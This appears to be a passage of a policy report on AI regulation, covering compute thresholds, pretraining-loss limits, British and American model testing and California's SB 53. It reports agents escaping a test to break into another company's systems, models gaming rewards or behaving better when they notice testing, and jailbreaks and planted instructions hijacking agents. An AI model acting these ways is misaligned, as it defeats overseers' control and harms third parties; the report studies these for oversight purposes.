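A regulator who planned for a few models a year would be overwhelmed. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast was then a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But developers can't be sure whether a relative threshold covers them unless they know the size of their rivals' largest runs, and a dangerous model can drop out of scope when somebody trains a bigger one.

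Their forecast concerns the size of training runs. A different estimate concerns what a run of a given size can achieve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today,

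operations needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

This is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, at *t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

Hooker (2024) had already made this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, using individual models as examples. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Seven months later, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth as many. Hooker concluded that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold.

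The sixfold rate is an average and may not hold for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves about 10% of the compute on a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, capabilities will take longer to reach small developers than the simple division suggests.

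Correcting the threshold for danger and correcting it for cost move it in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2029, a lawmaker who wanted to keep it at $155 million would have to raise it fivefold, to 5 × 10²⁶. Keeping it at the same capability would mean dividing it by 6⁵, or about 7,800, which gives 1.3 × 10²². The sixfold annual rate is not reliable over five years, but the two thresholds would move apart at any plausible rate.

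### Kaplan's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the history of a measure called pretraining loss for the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He and another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been far higher.

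This weakens one of the original arguments for thresholds. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them between one big training run, thousands of experiments and serving customers. They knew that Anthropic had a lot of computing power but guessed wrong about how much of it went into each model. The disclosure is also relevant to Kumar and Manning's forecast, which used public estimates of training compute and assumed that companies would keep putting most of it into their largest models.

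*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that Kaplan went further. He thought a developer that put no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results.

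The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. A LessWrong commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The company did not publish a figure for each model.

### Below the line in California

SB 53 attaches some duties to models and others to companies, so a model below the line does not free its developer of everything. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations last year, and now releases a better one that took 6 × 10²⁵. The definitions apply in this order:

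1. **Is it a foundation model?** The law means a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The new model qualifies.
2. **Did training use more than 10²⁶ operations?** The developer must add up the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total is 6 × 10²⁵, so this is not a "frontier model".
3. **Has the company ever trained a frontier model, or started to?** It did so last year, which makes it a "frontier developer".
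4. **Did the company and its affiliates take in more than $500 million in the previous year?** They did, so it is a "large frontier developer".

The company can release its new model without the transparency report that the law requires for a frontier model. It can also leave the model out of its published safety framework, which has to cover only its frontier models. If the company loses control of the model and someone is injured as a result, it does not have to report a critical safety incident, because the law defines such incidents only for frontier models.

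Because of last year's model, the company must still keep its framework up to date, follow it, report incidents involving that model and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A rival that trained an identical new model but had never crossed 10²⁶ would have no obligations under the law. In Europe, both companies would have to notify the Commission, since 6 × 10²⁵ is above the EU threshold.

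Anthropic's position resembles the first company's. It published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered. But its duties for any particular Claude model depend on a count that the public can't see. According to backslashN, the count behind the December disclosure includes reinforcement learning, so it roughly matches California's.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, ifeng reports. At Ho's rate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, so lawmakers would need to repeat it about that often.

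### What the threshold is still good for

The threshold is now a less effective filter for preventing catastrophe, but it still has some use for finding companies. A developer that has crossed it once stays under California's law and probably has the staff and chips to build the next dangerous model too. The problem is worse for international agreements. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal for countries to monitor large computing clusters and share algorithmic advances openly. It assumes that nobody could use those advances dangerously without a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, a secret project can be smaller than the planners assumed.

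The commenter who read "most" carefully also doubted that the situation was so bad. If Anthropic's Fable 5 model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, someone copying it would still need 10²⁶. The original compute figure and the efficiency gain are both guesses. Much depends on which capability the inspectors are trying to prevent, and a threshold agreed without naming that capability gives them no guidance.

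A limit on individual training runs is less useful to officials who care about national competitiveness. If the Diffusion Framework had survived, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a license. Kaplan's view that total compute still matters gives these officials a reason to control chips instead, because chip controls limit all of a rival's computing, not only its largest run. Officials who mostly want American companies to face fewer rules may be pleased that so few models exceed the threshold.

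California no longer needs a high compute threshold to spare small firms, because the law's revenue test already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. The state could lower the threshold considerably without making startups publish a full safety framework, though more of them would have to publish transparency reports. A lower threshold would make little difference to people concerned about biased hiring or unsafe chatbots.

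### Tests and company-level triggers

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body that represents large AI developers, argues that capability thresholds are more directly linked to risk than compute thresholds. A rule might apply to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether its training took 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁷. But a developer can't test a model for that capability until the model exists, and somebody has to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute to make that initial selection.

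Tests also detect gains that don't show up in a count of training operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were based on the assumption that larger training runs would drive progress, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. The same trained model may give a much better result if a user lets it reason for an hour instead of a minute.

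A second option is to regulate companies. California already does this in part with its revenue test. A blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation keeps the 10²⁶ line but covers only a handful of well-resourced developers. Regulating companies can cover a developer whose models all fall just below the line, unless the law applies only to developers that have crossed it at least once, as California's does. For now, the legal research group LawAI prefers compute thresholds combined with other measures to company-level thresholds, and it wants officials to be able to update the compute thresholds quickly.

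In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting all the compute a company spends on making its AI more capable, including experiments. This fits Kaplan's account of where the compute goes much better than a limit on a single run does, but someone has to separate capability research from safety research and product work. Westover and Sheffield admit that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly, and they would count doubtful cases as capability research.

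### A limit based on pretraining loss

The most developed alternative came from inside the industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published loss figures for OpenAI's models on November 22 and proposed that developers use them to set shared limits. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

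loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

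Pachocki argued that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict text, so developers can use loss to anticipate new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them. He expected transformative abilities once OpenAI's measure reached 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposed that companies commit not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Lawmakers never attached such a condition to the 10²⁶ threshold.

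The window may be months away. OpenAI's latest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to ifeng. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on a few released models.

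Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65, so a shared limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would first have to agree on the text.

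Kaplan answered Pachocki with Anthropic's figures and three objections. Both companies aim to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but they disagree about how to measure progress toward that aim.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. As evidence, he used OpenAI's figures and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

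| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. This is strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions other measurements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also argues that loss leaves out at least half of what matters, but still wants every developer to publish it.

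The second objection is that developers can game pretraining loss. A developer can make its loss look worse by changing the final phase of pretraining, or by training toward a slightly different objective, without making the finished product less capable. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by doing this. To lower a capability score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

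Kaplan also argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. If developers reward the wrong thing in even one of thousands of practice tasks, the model may learn to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated audits of its four latest models, misalignment scores improved as the models got larger, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan called it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed. Kaplan also admits that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

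Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Most of these measurements come after training, when the company already has the model and can use it to help develop the next one. Kaplan therefore supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

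## Government testing of AI models in Britain and the United States

A compute threshold can identify a model before training starts, but someone still has to test what the finished model can do. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute for this work in November 2023. The United States and Singapore set up similar bodies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The British and American institutes still test models, but both have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

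### What Britain promised in 2023

According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its scientists would start with four kinds of evaluation:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons
- **Societal impacts**, including biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy
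- **System safety and security**, mainly how easily an attacker can get around a model's safeguards
- **Loss of control**, including whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself

Supporters with any of the three aims could find a reason to back the institute. The second item addressed present harms, and the fourth addressed catastrophe. For those who cared about competitiveness, the government added that the institute would deepen Britain's stake in a "strategically important technology" and lead to wider use of AI. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reported that officials promised at the launch to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

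The institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The government had a scientific reason for this, since evaluations may miss some of what a model can do. This policy was also politically convenient, because the supporters never had to agree on what a bad result would be.

### Two new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

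In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That can only be true if the institute had done little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, but societal impacts had been one of its four stated priorities.

Loss of control remained one of the risks Britain would work on. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called it potentially catastrophic and something to avoid "at all costs". Some present harms also remained, but only those that were crimes, and the new team would work on fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The work would not cover harms such as bias in hiring systems.

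The American change went further. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old office's purpose as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its new role. Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He said the center would now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would compare American AI with that of adversaries.

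| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or no longer mentioned | Bias, discrimination and other societal impacts | Risks in general. The statement mentions neither bias nor loss of human control |
| Added | Criminal misuse team, work with defense scientists | Comparisons with "adversary" AI, checks for backdoors and foreign influence, resistance to foreign regulation, US dominance of technical standards |
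| Carried on | Tests of chemical, biological and hacking capability, of safeguards, and of loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers, tests of capabilities that threaten national security |

The voluntary agreements gave the American testers access to models before release. According to the free-market James Madison Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic began taking part in 2024 and other developers joined later.

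Lutnick's statement does not settle whether loss of control counts as a "demonstrable" risk. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack software, whereas loss of control is mostly a forecast. Someone who worries about it could still argue that catching a model deceiving its testers demonstrates something about the risk.

The international network of such institutes changed its name as well. The governments that prepared for its creation in Seoul in 2024 had described the institutes' role as "AI safety research, testing" and guidance, according to LawAI's analysis of Germany's plans for an institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, now calls the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The new name lists activities but not their purpose, which makes it easier for Britain, the United States and the other members to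 share. Germany instead plans to assign "security" to its information security office and "safety" to its network regulator.

### Measuring the distance to China

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the work. Lutnick summed up the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

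Some of the findings would have been useful under any commerce secretary. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

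Other findings served competitiveness more directly. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, and that the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The second finding came from a test of political slant, which is close to the work Kyle had told British scientists to avoid seven months earlier.

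CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Main result | What did not fit a story of American dominance |
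|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than the closest American equivalent on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall level of an American model from December 2025 | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against it |
| Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

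The figure of eight months comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express a model's lag in months, CAISI looks for the date when the best American models were at the same level. For DeepSeek V4, that was the release of GPT-5, eight months earlier.

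DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were nearly level in competition mathematics, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44% on PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and because developers cannot train on the questions in a private test.

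An official who wants the United States to stay ahead would naturally measure success by the lag in months. The lag doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, since a model eight months behind can still help someone attack a hospital. But people worried about catastrophe can treat it as a warning. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and strip out its safeguards, so the lag is also the time it takes for an ability to spread from a safeguarded American product to everyone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of an American model released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so the lag was about four months.

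Nothing in the reports suggests that Lutnick's aims determined the results. CAISI published prices that favored DeepSeek and security results that favored Z.ai. His aims did influence the choice of what to test, and none of these evaluations contains anything useful to a researcher studying hiring discrimination.

### For and against the narrower purpose

Kyle defended the British change by saying that the institute's staff were scientists and should not act as politicians. What counts as bias depends partly on values, and a government laboratory that ruled on it would soon have been drawn into disputes about elections and free speech. The division of labor also makes sense. As the government pointed out in 2023, only states hold the secret knowledge needed for some tests of national security risks. Universities don't need that knowledge to study problems such as biased hiring tools.

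Another argument in the American institute's favor is that it survived. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute under a new name. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a supporter's statement that the "core mission" would continue and that both parties backed it. Many people who worry about catastrophe would accept a focus on competitiveness if it was needed to keep a team that tests for biological weapons. Nobody knows whether Trump would have closed the institute without the new focus.

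Critics think more was lost than that. Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a shift away from reducing long-term risk and holding companies accountable, and toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The AI Now Institute objected to the British partnership with defense scientists. It saw the deal as a turn toward using frontier AI in defense, where the systems' own vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

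The objection about present harms is harder to answer than the one about long-term risk. Both countries kept testing for weapons and hacking and made the tests more demanding, but neither government named anyone to take over the work on bias. For supporters who had joined because of that work, the 2023 agreement ended when the institutes changed their names. If Hogarth is right about what the British institute had been doing all along, their practical loss may have been smaller than the formal one.

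### How much computing a test allows

Even when everyone agrees on what to test, the result can depend on a technical choice, the number of tokens testers allow an AI agent to use. The agent works through a task in many steps, each of which uses tokens. If it uses up its token budget before finishing, the test stops and the task counts as a failure. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when the institute raised these budgets.

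About 8% of the tasks in its main set of hacking tests were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. The 32-step attack on a simulated company network is a much longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens help because the agent can try something, check whether it worked, and correct its mistakes. They help much less when the agent gets no such feedback, and on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

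UK AISI summarizes a model's hacking ability as an "80% time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

Suppose a government decides that a model needs extra safeguards once its horizon reaches two hours. The two-hour line is invented, but the first and last rows below use the institute's measurements. The middle row assumes that the horizon rises steadily between them on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the budget by 20 multiplied the horizon by 6, so

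horizon ≈ 40 minutes × (budget ÷ 2.5 million)^0.6

| Budget per task | 80% time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 40 minutes | Below the line |
| 16 million tokens | about 2 hours | On the line |
| 50 million tokens | about 4 hours | Well above the line |

The model is the same in all three rows. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens reports that the model needs no extra safeguards, while one who stops at 20 million reports that it needs them.

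Someone who wants to prevent catastrophe would rely on the last row. A hostile government or a criminal gang will spend up to what the attack is worth to them, and 50 million tokens cost at most $174 at the prices CAISI lists for DeepSeek V4. This person would also want to see the score at 500 million tokens, because a score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

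Someone concerned about present harms may find the first row more realistic. Most fraud is cheap and aimed at many victims, so what a model can do for a few dollars matters. They might also object to the whole exercise, because a chatbot can give a depressed teenager bad advice in 200 tokens, and a bigger budget would not reveal the problem.

An official focused on competitiveness would first ask which country the model comes from. If it is American, the last row is good news about the American lead, and if it is Chinese, the same row is an argument for tighter chip controls. Either way, the official needs every model to have the same token budget. Equal budgets still don't make the comparison neutral, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger budget tends to widen the measured gap.

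CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 may have this problem. CAISI gave agents one million tokens for hacking tasks and half a million for one of the software tests. It weights tokens by type, so these figures are not directly comparable with the British ones. The eight-month lag might be longer or shorter with a budget of 50 million tokens. The July test of Kimi K3 allowed 100 million tokens for the simulated network attack.

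An attacker can also use a budget for repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, a rough guess from so small a sample, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% after 22 tries. A patient attacker could therefore nearly always succeed with a model that fails on most tries, though a real company would have defenders watching and the simulation had none.

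The size of the budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Using the small budget, UK AISI had estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. With the large one, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the earlier estimate to roughly three months. The British government had already listed the risk that evaluators underestimate models as a research topic in 2023. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports the results across all of them.

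### A voluntary program and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure share information about software flaws. The order also created a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

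The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing of new models. An analysis in Just Security added that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order provided a useful framework for regulation but regretted that it was not mandatory. The Brennan Center (2026) saw the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that AI posed serious risks to national security.

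Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Both models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

No one has described a test that led to the withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a jailbreak Amazon had found, and called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. A jailbreak alone is an odd reason to withdraw a model, because Kyle had said in 2025 that attackers could get around the safeguards of every model the British institute had tested.

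Export law was also poorly suited to the problem. It restricts what foreigners can get, but a model that helps with hacking is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. A Harvard Law Review blog essay called the export rules a "strained fit". The category that would have covered model weights was part of Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

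On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the U.S. government's request. The company got approval for a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the government as intervening case by case, without clear rules.

Critics on the left and right agreed that the government was now licensing AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could favor friendly companies. It points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, says an involuntary approval system emerged within a month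 of Trump's order, as its author had predicted at the signing. The James Madison Institute fears that officials who control a release could extract concessions about what a model is allowed to say. Their agreement is incompletely theorized too. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a limited power to restrict models, subject to court review, while the James Madison Institute argues against giving the White House such leverage at all.

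### What outsiders can find out

The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models around the start of August but had not released it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. Allen (2026) set out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

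In September the two sides narrowed Protect Democracy's request to four items: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal authority for all of it. On October 30 the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it refused despite the September agreement.

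The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. It lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Officials cited three exemptions for that document, which protect classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged discussions within the government.

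Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, which is why CAISI keeps PortBench private, and a detailed test for biological weapons could serve as instructions for making one. These reasons are much weaker for keeping the partners' names or the legal authority secret, and it is hard to see how a list of the types of model covered would help anyone build a weapon.

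Outsiders can partly work out what the American tests are for, but not what counts as passing. The June order came after Anthropic's announcement about hacking and is mainly about cybersecurity. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for American models, tested with some of their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model, scored 57 to GPT-5.5's 41 on a test of writing attack software, and 66 to GPT-5.5's 71 on a set of hacking puzzles. Neither score is accompanied by a stated limit that a model must stay below.

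Anyone can read how CAISI tested a Chinese model, including the token budget, but the rules for American models before release are secret. A developer that negotiates with the government presumably learns some of these rules, but its customers do not, and neither do the private evaluators who might otherwise check whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

Britain has been more open than Kyle promised. He said in Munich that the institute would share its results on foreign models with allies and not discuss them in public, yet UK AISI put its name to the published assessment of Kimi K3. The institute has never had a pass mark to disclose, because it does not decide which models are released. It depends on developers for early access to models, and most leading developers are American. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes whether the secret framework stops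 these companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

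## Incident reporting and California's frontier AI law

The federal rules for testing American models before release are secret, so outsiders often learn what a model can do only after something has gone wrong. Requiring developers to report incidents should at least ensure that a government finds out. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law to require this of frontier model developers. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into another company's systems. A state official said the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

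### From preventing disasters to gathering evidence

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Wiener designed SB 1047 to prevent disasters, and it would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes both bills.

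| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer adopts safety protocols and must be able to shut the model down completely | No specific safeguards. Large developers publish and follow a safety framework of their own design |
| Before release | Developer assesses the model and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes a transparency report |
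| Independent audit | Required | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Changes to the law's scope | A new state board decides | A state department advises the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offense | $1 million per violation |

For a training run with $100 million of compute, the penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat.

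Mission Local reports that eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He cited the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, as one source of such evidence.

Newsom also commissioned a group of academics to advise the state. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), they argued that AI companies know the most about their models' risks and that policymakers need access to this knowledge. They compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. According to Inside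 Global Tech (2025), the group expected that an "adverse event" would be hard to define clearly and that a government might not have enough staff to monitor the reports.

Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as the first transparency requirement of its kind in the country.

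The law's purpose had changed along with its contents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed without making any model safer, as long as officials know more in 2027 than in 2025.

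More people could accept this purpose, because someone who feared catastrophe could treat SB 53 as a first step, while someone who thought the danger was science fiction could expect the evidence to show that. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) touch on each of the supporters' three main aims. They begin by declaring that California leads the world in AI, then warn about biological attacks and loss of control and mention protecting consumers. They do not say what evidence would justify stricter rules.

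### Who moved, and what it cost

Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 but signed his later bill, SB 53. Anthropic's position changed less. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it, and in 2025 the company supported SB 53. Unions, civil society groups and AI safety organizations also backed SB 53. The bill included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which gave some of them a reason to support it that had little to do with preventing catastrophe.

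Most of the industry's trade groups did not come around. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless Wiener changed it. He made many changes in early September 2025, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. The amendments:

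- removed independent audits, which an earlier version required from 2030
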